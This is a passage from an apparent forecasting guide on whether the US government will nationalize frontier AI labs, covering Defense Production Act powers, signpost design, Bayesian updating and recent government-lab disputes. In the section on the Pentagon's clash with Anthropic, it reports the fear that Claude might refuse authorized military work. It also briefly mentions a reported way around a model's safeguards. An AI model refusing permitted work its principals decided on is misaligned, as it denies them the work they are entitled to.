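Some of this transfers to AI. The closest equivalent of the oil price is the value of the labs' work, whether in profits or in military advantage. As that value rises, a government gains more by taking control. The finding about institutions suggests watching the limits on presidential power, such as whether courts let a president take over property without authorization from Congress. The waves of nationalization suggest also watching for another democracy nationalizing one of its own AI companies, a signpost that American forecasters could easily overlook.

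But AI labs differ from oil companies in large ways, besides the risk that a lab's researchers would leave. Many of the oil companies were foreign, which helped to make nationalization popular, while the US government would be taking over American firms. The model is also about revenue, while most arguments for taking over AI labs are about security. A high oil price affects every producing country at once, so it can identify a dangerous period but not which government will act. The labs' rising value is similarly an early sign, but a poor guide to when a takeover would happen.

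### Legal authority in late 2026

The president can no longer seize companies under the DPA, but can still compel them to accept national defense contracts and can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that a literal reading of the DPA could allow officials to reserve the computing power needed for frontier training. Every training run outside a government project might then have to stop, even though the companies' ownership would not change. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

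These compulsory powers are temporary. When a House subcommittee discussed renewing them, they were due to expire on September 30, 2025, according to Ankura's *5 Key Takeaways From The House Financial Services Committee Hearing* (2025). Congress later extended them to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extended them again, to December 11, 2026. Trump signed the stopgap law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

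Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected Congress to respond to the December deadline with full-year funding, another short extension or a mix of both. Another routine extension of the DPA would be weak evidence about AI, because Congress has other reasons to keep the law. If the law lapsed, officials would lose the power to compel contracts but could still use its permanent section on voluntary agreements.

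Changes to the powers would be more informative than a new date. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) posted a proposed rewrite that would limit the president's control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year. To extend that control by 180 days, the president would have to report to Congress that the extension was essential for national defense. If the limit covered AI chips, officials could still divert them to a government project, though probably not for long enough to keep control of the industry.

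A headline that the president has "invoked the Defense Production Act" also means little on its own. Administrations of both parties have used the law to subsidize favored industries (Grabow 2026, *The Defense Production Act*). Trump's five energy decisions in April 2026 authorized loans, purchases and similar support, not compulsion, according to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*. The law normally requires notice to Congress and a waiting period before such support, but the president waived those conditions in all five cases, so forecasters can't count on the law's procedures to provide a warning.

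Delegation is a more useful step to watch. A president can assign DPA powers to a department, whose officials can then use them without asking the president each time. A September order let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain powers over energy (*Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments*, 2026). The same could happen with AI. But under a 2012 order the Commerce Department already holds these powers for most goods and services that no other department covers, so officials might be able to act without a new delegation.

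Some draft bills mention nationalization directly. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The Cairo Review reads this as a sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate policy plan. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses similar language. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models and develop options for Congress, including nationalization.

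A mandate to study "potential nationalization" does not grant the power to nationalize. The 1916 law let the president "take possession and assume control", so Wilson needed only to issue an order. For one of these drafts to lead to such a power, Congress would have to pass it, the president would have to sign it, the study would have to recommend nationalization, and Congress would have to pass a second law granting the power. With even odds at each of these four steps, one draft in sixteen would succeed. The real chance is surely lower, since most bills never get a vote. A forecaster should therefore record these drafts as early signs of intent in Congress and leave the entry for legal authority unchanged.

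### Choosing between early and reliable signs

Whether an early sign is worth its extra false alarms depends on what the forecaster would do with the warning.

Suppose that preparing for nationalization takes nine months and costs a charity $1 million. If the charity finishes before a takeover, it avoids $10 million in losses. The figures below are invented, apart from the earlier 6% starting probability, which gives 60 takeovers in 1,000 possible futures.

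| | Early sign | Late sign |
|---|---|---|
| Appears before a takeover | 42 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Appears without a takeover | 188 of 940 | 9 of 940 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 18% | 86% |
| Takeovers with at least nine months' notice | 42 | 6 |
| Losses avoided | $420 million | $60 million |
| Cost of preparing after every alarm | $230 million | $63 million |
| Net result over 1,000 futures | Gain of $190 million | Loss of $3 million |

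Acting on the early sign saves money even though the sign is wrong more than four times out of five. The late sign is usually right, but acting on it loses a little money. If preparation were less valuable, with only $5 million at stake, acting on the early sign would also lose money, because it would cost $230 million and avoid $210 million in losses.

The charity could also prepare in stages. After the early sign, it might copy its research data and negotiate the right to take its work elsewhere, which would waste little if the alarm were false. It could wait for a later sign before making the expensive move, provided these first steps had cut the time needed to move from nine months to a few weeks.

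### When the steps are secret

Officials can hide many of the most useful signs. The June 2026 order provides for classified testing and confidentiality when labs give the government early access to their models. According to The Cairo Review, the government gave no public evidence for its concern about Fable 5, and the details remain classified or disputed. The Cairo Review also reports that the Commerce Department published a page about xAI, Google and Microsoft joining its voluntary testing program, then soon removed it.

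Ordinary preparation can also happen without the public knowing. In June, Trump used the DPA to set up voluntary agreements with weapons makers. In CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, a Pentagon official said he had been working on this since about September. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* dates the president's memo to Thursday, June 11. The White House released it on a Tuesday, so anyone relying on published presidential documents would have learned of the decision at least five days after Trump made it.

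When a step toward nationalization can be kept secret, hearing nothing about it is weaker evidence against nationalization. For example, suppose a lab's model weights are moved to a government facility in 80% of futures with nationalization and 20% of those without it. If the public always learned of the move, the chance of hearing nothing would be 20% with nationalization and 80% without, so hearing nothing would reduce a 6% forecast to about 1.6%.

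Now suppose that only one such move in four becomes public. The chance of hearing nothing is then:

- with nationalization, 1 − (0.80 × 0.25) = 80%
- without nationalization, 1 − (0.20 × 0.25) = 95%

If no report of the move appears, the forecast now falls only from 6% to about 5%. A confirmed report would still raise it to 20%, assuming secrecy reduces the chance of hearing about the move by the same proportion whether or not nationalization follows. That assumption may be wrong, because officials planning a takeover would probably guard the move more carefully than officials only protecting the weights from spies. In that case, a confirmed report would raise the forecast by less.

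Forecasters can look for traces that are harder to hide. A secret project still needs electricity, buildings and people, so forecasters can track power connections, construction permits, jobs that require security clearances, and unexplained departures from the labs. Public companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet, also have to tell investors about some major changes.

Silence can also be a signpost when people expected new information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. If several labs suddenly stopped publishing the safety reports that normally accompany their models, a forecaster could suspect government secrecy, though commercial rivalry would be another explanation.

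### A template for writing signposts

Each signpost should have six entries: the development, the mechanism that connects it to the outcome, the threshold at which it counts, the source that will show it, the expected lead time and an expiry date. The mechanism helps exclude coincidences. If the forecaster can't explain how a development would lead toward nationalization, it probably shouldn't be on the list.

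The examples below are for the question drafted earlier, which covers January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2029. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

| | Rival breakthrough | New power over labs | Delegation of DPA powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signpost** | A Chinese model overtakes American ones at hacking | Congress moves to authorize control of frontier labs | The president assigns compulsory powers over AI to a department |
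| **Mechanism** | Officials who fear losing the race want fast, direct control | The president could take over a lab by order | Named officials could compel contracts or redirect computing power |
| **Threshold** | CAISI reports that a Chinese model scored higher than every US model in the same set of hacking tests | The House or Senate passes a bill that lets officials direct training and release, or take possession of a lab; studies don't count | A published order names AI models, AI chips or data centers and delegates the power to compel; loans and voluntary agreements don't count |
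| **Source** | CAISI's published evaluations | Congress.gov | Federal Register |
| **Expected lead time** | 3 to 24 months | 1 to 18 months | A few days to 6 months |
| **Expiry date** | December 31, 2028 | January 3, 2029 | June 30, 2029, or earlier if the compulsory powers lapse |

The lead times are judgments informed by the historical cases, so the ranges are wide. The forecaster should replace them as better evidence comes in.

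The signposts expire at different times for different reasons. The one for a Chinese breakthrough expires a year before the deadline, because a breakthrough in November 2029 could well lead to a takeover, but probably not before the question closes. The one for Congress expires when the two-year Congress that begins in January 2027 ends, because any bill that hasn't become law by then dies. Delegation can still matter if it happens late, but only while there are compulsory powers to delegate. If those powers lapse and Congress later restores them, the forecaster should write a new entry based on the new law.

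## Testing whether a development separates the end states

A signpost's diagnostic value is how well it separates the end states. If a development is equally probable under all of them, a signpost based on it has no diagnostic value, even with a clear threshold, a public source and a long lead time.

Suppose Congress holds televised hearings at which senators shout at the heads of three frontier labs. People on every side would call the hearings a turning point, but if they were 80% likely under each end state, they wouldn't change the forecast. The starting probabilities worked out earlier were about 6% for nationalization, 10% for partnership and 84% for arm's length. Multiplying each by 80% gives 4.8%, 8% and 67.2%, which add up to 80%. Dividing each by that total returns the original 6%, 10% and 84%.

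A dull event can be far more informative than a dramatic one. Few people would notice a federal job advertisement for someone to manage frontier training runs, but officials would have no reason to post it if they meant to leave training to the labs.

### The method of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, thought that analysts often go wrong by picking the explanation they find most plausible and then collecting evidence that fits it. Much of that evidence fits the rival explanations equally well. Heuer compared such evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. His remedy, described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), is called analysis of competing hypotheses.

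The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the steps. A group with different views lists the possible hypotheses, because people are poor at thinking of them all. They list the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one, then draw a grid with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. They work one row at a time, judging how well the item fits each hypothesis, and remove items that fit every hypothesis. Then they try to reject hypotheses instead of confirming a favorite, and check whether their conclusion depends on one or two items that could be wrong. Finally, they name future events that would change their minds.

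For AI labs, the hypotheses are the three end states, and most of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, another former intelligence officer, adapted the grid to that situation in their handbook *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts start with a separate list of indicators for each possible future, as in the CIA's primer, then rate how likely each indicator is in its own future and in all the others, on a five-point scale from highly likely to highly unlikely. They keep an indicator that is highly likely in its own future and highly unlikely in the others, and they drop or rewrite any that score about the same in all of them. *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012), a set of slides from Pherson's company, Pherson Associates, adds that analysts need to define descriptive words such as "nervous" or "abnormal" in tangible terms. "Close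 ties with government" needs the same kind of definition.

The five-point scale fixes a weakness in the original grid, where analysts usually mark an item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Suppose a sign has a 90% chance of appearing under nationalization and a 30% chance under each of the other two end states. An analyst could reasonably mark it consistent with all three and delete it, discarding evidence that favors nationalization by a likelihood ratio of three.

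### Whether the method improves judgment

Few experiments have tested these methods, and the results are mixed. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* covers several older studies. In 2000, Folker ran two controlled experiments with analysts at military intelligence centers, and structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of them. In 2004, Cheikes and colleagues found that Heuer's method reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no professional background in intelligence. Experienced analysts may already reason this way informally, without the grid.

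A later test by Dhami and colleagues (2019) was less favorable. It randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to work with or without Heuer's method on a task with a calculable answer. The analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps. Evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) is more directly relevant to signposts. Analysts who had just trained in the method were better than an untrained group at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts helped much more, reducing the average error by 61%.

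This suggests using the grid to choose signs, then setting the probabilities with Bayes' rule and the average of several people's estimates. The evidence for that advice isn't strong, because the two recent papers share authors and a similar design, so they aren't independent, and the experiments on Heuer's method used short exercises instead of questions that take three years to resolve.

Imagining futures in detail can also make forecasts less accurate. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political forecasting, found this effect in two experiments where people developed scenarios. Heuer and Pherson reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline what might happen, not to predict it. That defense doesn't help much here, because a nationalization forecaster needs to estimate a probability.

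### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 is a good first test. Anthropic had let the government use its model, Claude, except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts.

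In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government. She saw no basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorized and necessary. The judges wrote that what counted was "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's open and honest enforcement of restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

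The two rulings concern different legal powers, so they conflict less than the headlines suggest. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. In practice, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work, while the ruling leaves other federal agencies free to use it.

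The designation is consistent with all three end states. Under arm's length, a customer and a supplier failed to agree on terms. Under partnership, officials punished one lab so that the others would join on the government's terms. Under nationalization, officials decided that no private company should limit military use, and they will later take that decision away from companies. If anything, removing Claude is slight evidence against an early takeover of Anthropic, because a government about to seize a model would have little reason to remove it from its own systems.

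We could tell these readings apart by learning what officials want in exchange for lifting the designation. If they want different contract terms, the lab remains at arm's length. If they want a standing role in how Anthropic trains Claude, and the company agrees, that would be partnership. An order under the DPA to supply Claude without its restrictions would be a real step toward nationalization, but it would meet the definition only if it also covered the training and release of Anthropic's best model. The two court rulings don't show what officials want, since they concern how the Pentagon may treat a supplier and give officials no power over training or release.

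### The restriction on Fable 5

The June 2026 restriction on Fable 5 came much closer to government control of a release. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions, but access stopped anyway. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the government now had the power and willingness to stop a frontier model from spreading, but had not settled what evidence should be enough to justify doing so. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, predicted a period when an executive branch with little technical talent would judge releases "on vibes".

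A forecaster who thinks the labs will stay at arm's length can compare the restriction to a product recall, since regulators stop the sale of unsafe food and cars without running the companies that make them. Someone who expects partnership would see an emergency that neither side wants to repeat, and would expect them to look for an agreed procedure instead. Someone who expects nationalization would see a rehearsal in which officials learned that they could cut off a leading model almost overnight. The restriction is hard to reconcile with a future in which officials never interfere with a release, but labs can remain at arm's length even if officials sometimes interfere.

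The terms for restoring access would matter more. If officials only withdrew their objection, the comparison to a recall would hold. If Anthropic promised to clear later releases with them, a partnership would have begun. If officials decided which customers could have the model back and when, they would have had the control over releases that makes up half of nationalization, at least for a few weeks.

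The industry's response also shows why greater control doesn't always mean a step toward nationalization. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a proposal that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis made about a month later for a standards body funded by the labs and backed by Washington. Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass review before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Under the definitions used here, the voluntary phase could count as partnership, provided the body gave officials a standing say and the labs agreed to hold back models that failed. The compulsory phase would be arm's length, like drug approval. The plan could therefore move from partnership to arm's length as it became stricter, which doesn't fit a view of the three end states as points on a single scale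 of control.

### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The White House withdrew one version of its June 2026 executive order in late May, then released a slightly modified one. The final order rejects any licensing of frontier models and relies on the voluntary 30-day testing window.

The government would be likely to seek early access to models under every end state. Officials who want the government to remain an ordinary customer and regulator would still want to know about upcoming models. Those building a partnership could begin with early access, and those considering a takeover would learn which models were worth taking. The text of the order fits the arm's-length end state best, because it gives the government no say in a launch. But the Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access and constant consultation, whether or not that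 expectation is written down.

The best evidence would come from a disagreement between the testers and a lab. If the testers object and the lab launches on schedule without being punished, the arrangement is what it appears to be. If several labs hold back models because officials asked them to, with no legal duty, partnership has probably begun in practice. The signpost should require evidence that officials asked for the delay, because labs also delay for their own reasons. In November, Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

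Making the tests mandatory might be a smaller change than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a launch, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. When a bill makes testing mandatory, a forecaster would want to check whether it also lets the government block a release before changing the forecast.

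The September accord is even lighter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, his AI adviser, treated the job as done, while Amodei called the accord "a start".

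As written, the accord fits the arm's-length end state, since the companies check themselves. It could grow into partnership, because it gives the president and the labs a reason to keep meeting. It could also precede nationalization, if the companies break their promises and officials conclude that self-regulation has failed. Its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves that possibility open.

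Forecasters can learn more from where the auditors send their findings. If the auditors report only to company boards, the labs remain at arm's length from the government. If the findings also go to the administration's Super Intelligence Force, and the companies agree to wait for its answer before a launch, the arrangement would be a partnership. Nationalization would need a legal step beyond the accord, such as a law that let officials take over a lab after a bad audit. The reporting arrangements may become public early in the question period, soon after the companies' December deadline for hiring auditors.

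### Sharpening "takes a stake"

In an interview on September 28, TIME asked Trump whether he would nationalize the frontier labs, and he said no. When the magazine then asked why the government had not taken shares in them, as it had with Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). A forecaster who counts "I might" as a sign of nationalization is ignoring the answer just before it. But the denial is also weak evidence, since a president would probably deny such a plan under any end state until he was ready to act. There is little other evidence. Altman's 5% plan is only a reported offer, and both Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

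The phrase "takes a stake" covers very different deals. CBS News lists several of the 41 federal holdings that Cato counted:

- a golden share in U.S. Steel, with a veto over some corporate decisions;
- 10% of Trilogy Metals, a mineral exploration company;
- about 2% of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries;
- warrants to buy 5% of Lithium Americas, in exchange for letting it defer loan payments.

Some deals can be mistaken for government ownership stakes. For example, a January 2026 rule gives the US government a share of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales in China, but Mint distinguishes this from owning part of Nvidia.

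The 41 holdings also make a new stake less informative. When the government rarely bought shares, a purchase suggested unusual interest in the company. Now it holds shares in dozens of businesses whose managers still run them, so a small stake in OpenAI would fit all three end states. Officials might then leave the company alone, work more closely with it, or buy a larger share.

Rewriting "takes a stake" as "takes a stake with board seats or a veto over releases" fixes this. The chances below are invented, and the starting probabilities are the same as for the congressional hearings.

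| End state | Starting probability | Chance of any stake | Probability after any stake | Chance of a stake with board seats or a release veto | Probability after such a stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | 6% | 50% | 7% | 30% | 30% |
| Partnership | 10% | 50% | 12% | 25% | 42% |
| Arm's length | 84% | 40% | 81% | 2% | 28% |

Observing any government stake barely changes the forecast, while observing the sharper version cuts the probability of the arm's-length end state from 84% to 28%. But the sharper sign has only about a 6% overall chance of appearing, compared with 42% for any stake, so a list of only such signs could go years without any of them appearing.

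The rewritten sign still does little to separate nationalization from partnership. To tell them apart, the forecaster needs to know whether the company agreed to the terms and can later end them. Splitting the sign into a release veto and a board seat would also help. A release veto that a lab willingly accepts already meets the definition of partnership, so it confirms that outcome rather than predicting it. A single board seat falls short of the definition and might come earlier.

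A government list of "national champions", companies it favors as strategic assets, would not by itself separate the three end states. The Cairo Review uses the term for Intel, which is still a private company. A list that brought companies subsidies and contracts would fit arm's length. One that companies joined by agreeing to consult officials before each release would fit partnership, and one that subjected them to binding orders on training and release would fit nationalization.

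### The labs' calls for regulation

On November 30, 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, leaders of several labs called within hours of each other for limits on AI, but Axios described quite different requests. Only Amodei suggested government authority to block training or releases, so recording this as the industry asking for that power would be inaccurate. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with labs proving their safeguards before going further. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

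Amodei's position wasn't new either. He had argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI's shift in September was probably more informative, because it had previously resisted regulation. The Standard's *In shift, OpenAI calls for US rules on powerful AI* reports that the company called voluntary commitments inadequate and asked for binding federal rules.

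The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), contains more detail. It proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and rules to pace the frontier as a whole. One of the speed limits would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

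The proposal would add a lot of regulation, but it would leave the labs separate from the government because officials could only block what the labs do. It could lead to partnership if, before Congress acted, the labs put it into practice themselves and gave officials an ongoing say in their decisions. It could also make nationalization easier by building an agency with the staff and experience to run a lab, and by getting the public used to officials making the decisions.

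The powers a bill would give officials distinguish the end states. Power to make a lab resume training, change a model or hand it over would be much stronger evidence of nationalization than power to halt a model. It also helps to record who would hold the power, since Amodei wants a federal agency with legal authority, while Hassabis's standards body would depend on industry funding.

These calls should move a forecast less for two reasons. First, the labs don't write the laws, and the administration has shown little enthusiasm. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. Second, the plan might not constrain an unwilling company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of it but doubts that testing and audits would be effective, because such a company could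 complete the paperwork and carry on as before. If he is right, even a new law might change little inside the labs.

### Why the same signs are weaker in China

Many signs that would be informative in the United States are nearly useless in China, where labs already deal with Communist Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory model registration, state customers and official guidance on conduct. The Cairo Review calls this state steering. Because Beijing can use these tools on private companies, it has less need to own them.

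A government-backed board seat can be stronger evidence about the end state in one country than in another. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and gained one of its three board seats. ByteDance's own managers went on running the business. Chinese officials might make such a deal with an AI lab whether they planned to take it over or leave it alone, so the deal's likelihood ratio is close to one. A similar deal with OpenAI would be a shock and would sharply reduce the probability of the arm's-length end state.

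Official language can also mislead foreign readers. Chinese policy documents call for AI that is "safe, reliable, controllable", which in English sounds like preparation for a takeover. In military AI the phrase does give the state final authority, but it doesn't require a leading lab to become a state company. Officials use such phrases routinely, so another speech containing them is almost no evidence of coming nationalization.

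The definition of nationalization is also a problem for China, because a strict reader might say that Beijing has had authority over both training and release for years. If so, there is nothing left to forecast, and signs of control can only confirm the present situation. A question about China should instead ask whether the state has moved a lab's research or its models into a state body.

The most useful Chinese signposts would be steps that damage the private sector, because Beijing has good reasons to avoid them. Chinese labs depend on elite engineers, open research and commercial customers, and a lab that lost its best people to rivals could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese lab Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to AI. Officials who stopped labs like his from publishing model weights, or moved their researchers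 into a state company, would be accepting damage that steering avoids.

### A matrix for US signposts

The matrix below rates how likely each of eight signs would be to appear during the question period (2027 to 2029) if a given end state were coming. "Highly likely" means more than 80%, "likely" 60% to 80%, "possible" 40% to 60%, "unlikely" 10% to 40% and "highly unlikely" less than 10%. The ratings are judgments.

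| Sign | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's length | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon bars a lab's models from defense work | Possible | Possible | Possible | Drop |
| Officials use the DPA to make a lab supply a model without its usage limits | Unlikely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely | Keep |
| Officials get a released model withdrawn | Likely | Possible | Possible | Sharpen: who decides when it returns, and to whom? |
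| A lab gives officials early access for testing | Highly likely | Highly likely | Highly likely | Drop |
| Several labs delay launches because officials asked, with no legal duty | Possible | Highly likely | Unlikely | Keep |
| Through 2028, the accord's auditors report only to company boards | Possible | Unlikely | Highly likely | Keep |
| The government gains board seats at a lab | Unlikely | Unlikely | Highly unlikely | Keep |
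| Congress lets an agency block releases | Possible | Possible | Possible | Sharpen: can the agency also order training or a release? |

It would be a mistake to drop the matrix's rows on the DPA and board seats because their ratings are only one step apart. In the stake example, "unlikely" and "highly unlikely" were also one step apart, but they stood for 30% and 2%, a ratio of fifteen. "Highly likely" and "likely" can differ by a factor of at most about 1.7 (100% against 60%). Verbal ratings are therefore good enough for discarding common signs that fit every end state, but rare signs need numerical probabilities before anyone discards them.

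Two or three people should fill in the matrix separately before they compare answers. If their ratings differ by two steps or more, they have often imagined different events, and the signpost needs a more precise definition. If they agree about the event but still disagree about the rating, they should keep their separate ratings and average the probabilities they used to reach them.

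## Weighting signposts and updating when they disagree

Verbal ratings are good enough for choosing which signs to watch, but not for working out where a forecast should end up when two signs point in opposite directions. Suppose the US government buys a minority stake in a frontier lab, and officials then accept a voluntary accord with the labs in place of a statute. The stake looks like a step toward government control and the accord like a step away from it, but their effects on the forecast don't cancel out when calculated.

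### Two signs and three end states

The example takes its starting probabilities for each end state from the IAPS workshop's probabilities for five forms of government project. Grouped as before, these give 11% for nationalization (government lab, nationalization and legal compulsion) and 23% for partnership (consortium and private contractor). The remaining 66% goes to arm's length.

This regrouping is rough. The 66% covers every future that fails the strict test in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, including some that belong under partnership, such as one where a lab gives officials an ongoing say over releases but never hands over a model. Some consortiums might be compulsory, which would put them under nationalization. The workshop's figures also cover a longer period than the four-year 6%, 10% and 84% worked out earlier, but their larger numbers for nationalization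 and partnership make the arithmetic easier to follow.

The likelihoods are invented for illustration. The stake has a 60% chance of appearing if nationalization is coming, 60% if partnership is coming and 30% if the labs will stay at arm's length. The accord has only a 20% chance if nationalization is coming, because officials who want to run training and releases would seldom settle for a promise, and a 50% chance in each of the other two cases. As before, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by its likelihood and divides each product by the sum of the products.

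| End state | Start | Likelihood of the stake | After the stake | Likelihood of the accord | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | 11% | 0.6 | 16% | 0.2 | 7% |
| Partnership | 23% | 0.6 | 34% | 0.5 | 38% |
| Arm's length | 66% | 0.3 | 49% | 0.5 | 55% |

Partnership ends 15 points above its starting probability, while the other two end states finish below theirs. Multiplying the two likelihoods for each end state gives 0.12 for nationalization, 0.30 for partnership and 0.15 for arm's length. The average of these products, weighted by the starting probabilities, is 0.18, and only an end state above that average gains probability. The stake counted against arm's length and the accord counted against nationalization, but neither counted against partnership. A forecaster who treats government control as a single scale would miss this shift and report no change.

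Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. If the accord's chances were 10%, 25% and 25%, the result would be identical. With three end states, each sign has a separate likelihood ratio for each pair:

| Pair | Stake | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalization against arm's length | 2 | 0.4 |
| Partnership against arm's length | 2 | 1 |
| Nationalization against partnership | 1 | 0.4 |

The ratios of 1 show that the stake can't separate nationalization from partnership, and the accord can't separate partnership from arm's length.

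The order of the signs makes no difference to the result. If the accord had come first, the probability of nationalization would have dropped to about 5%, and the stake would then have brought it back up to 7%. A forecaster who gets a different answer when the order changes is probably giving the latest headline too much weight.

### Weights that add

Multiplying ratios becomes awkward with a long list of signs. In 1941, while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, Alan Turing used logarithms to turn the multiplication into addition. The statistician I. J. Good worked with him at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, and spent much of his later career on the idea. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defines the weight of a piece of evidence as the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds. Turing's unit was the deciban:

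weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A likelihood ratio of 1 has a weight of zero, and a ratio below 1 has a negative weight. Ratios of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 are worth about 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 decibans. I. J. Good thought that one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest difference in evidence that a person could perceive.

The starting odds also become logarithms, and every new sign adds to them or subtracts from them.

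| | Nationalization against arm's length | Partnership against arm's length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | −7.8 | −4.6 |
| Stake | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Accord | −4.0 | 0 |
| Final odds | −8.8 | −1.6 |

Two steps turn the last row back into probabilities. Dividing each figure by 10 and raising 10 to that power gives 0.13 for nationalization and 0.70 for partnership, with arm's length fixed at 1. Dividing these three numbers by their total, 1.83, then gives the same 7%, 38% and 55%.

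Decibans also show how much evidence a claim would need. Moving from the 6% starting probability to the Manifold traders' 47% means multiplying the odds by about 14. That takes 11.5 decibans of evidence, or nearly four independent signs as strong as the stake.

The absence of a sign has a weight too. Good illustrates this with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, adding 3 decibans. Each other number subtracts about 1, so three throws without a six roughly cancel one six. Likewise, if the deadline passes without a stake, the likelihoods are 0.4 under nationalization and 0.7 under arm's length, a ratio of 4 to 7, or −2.4 decibans.

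These numbers can be checked against Turing's finding that, on average, evidence should multiply the odds of a false hypothesis by 1. If arm's length is true, there is a 30% chance of a stake, which doubles the odds of nationalization, and a 70% chance of no stake, which multiplies them by 4/7. The average is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 1. If someone plans to double the odds after a stake and leave them alone otherwise, the average is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3, and their forecast will drift toward nationalization even when it isn't coming.

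### Finding the numbers

I. J. Good thought it was easier to judge the likelihood ratio directly than to judge each likelihood and divide. The chance that the government buys exactly 7% of Anthropic in March 2028 is tiny under every end state, and nobody could estimate it well. Many people could still say whether such a purchase is twice as likely if partnership is coming.

The ratio can sometimes be estimated from past cases. Among the six past episodes that met the counting rule, the president backed the one takeover and none of the other five proposals. The raw frequencies are 1 in 1 and 0 in 5, which give an infinite ratio, and six cases are too few to justify that. Laplace's rule of succession changes the frequencies to 2/3 and 1/7, for a ratio of 4.7. Even this is on the high side, because the sign was noticed only after the outcomes were known. The ratio also applies only once somebody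 has made a serious proposal, since all six cases had one.

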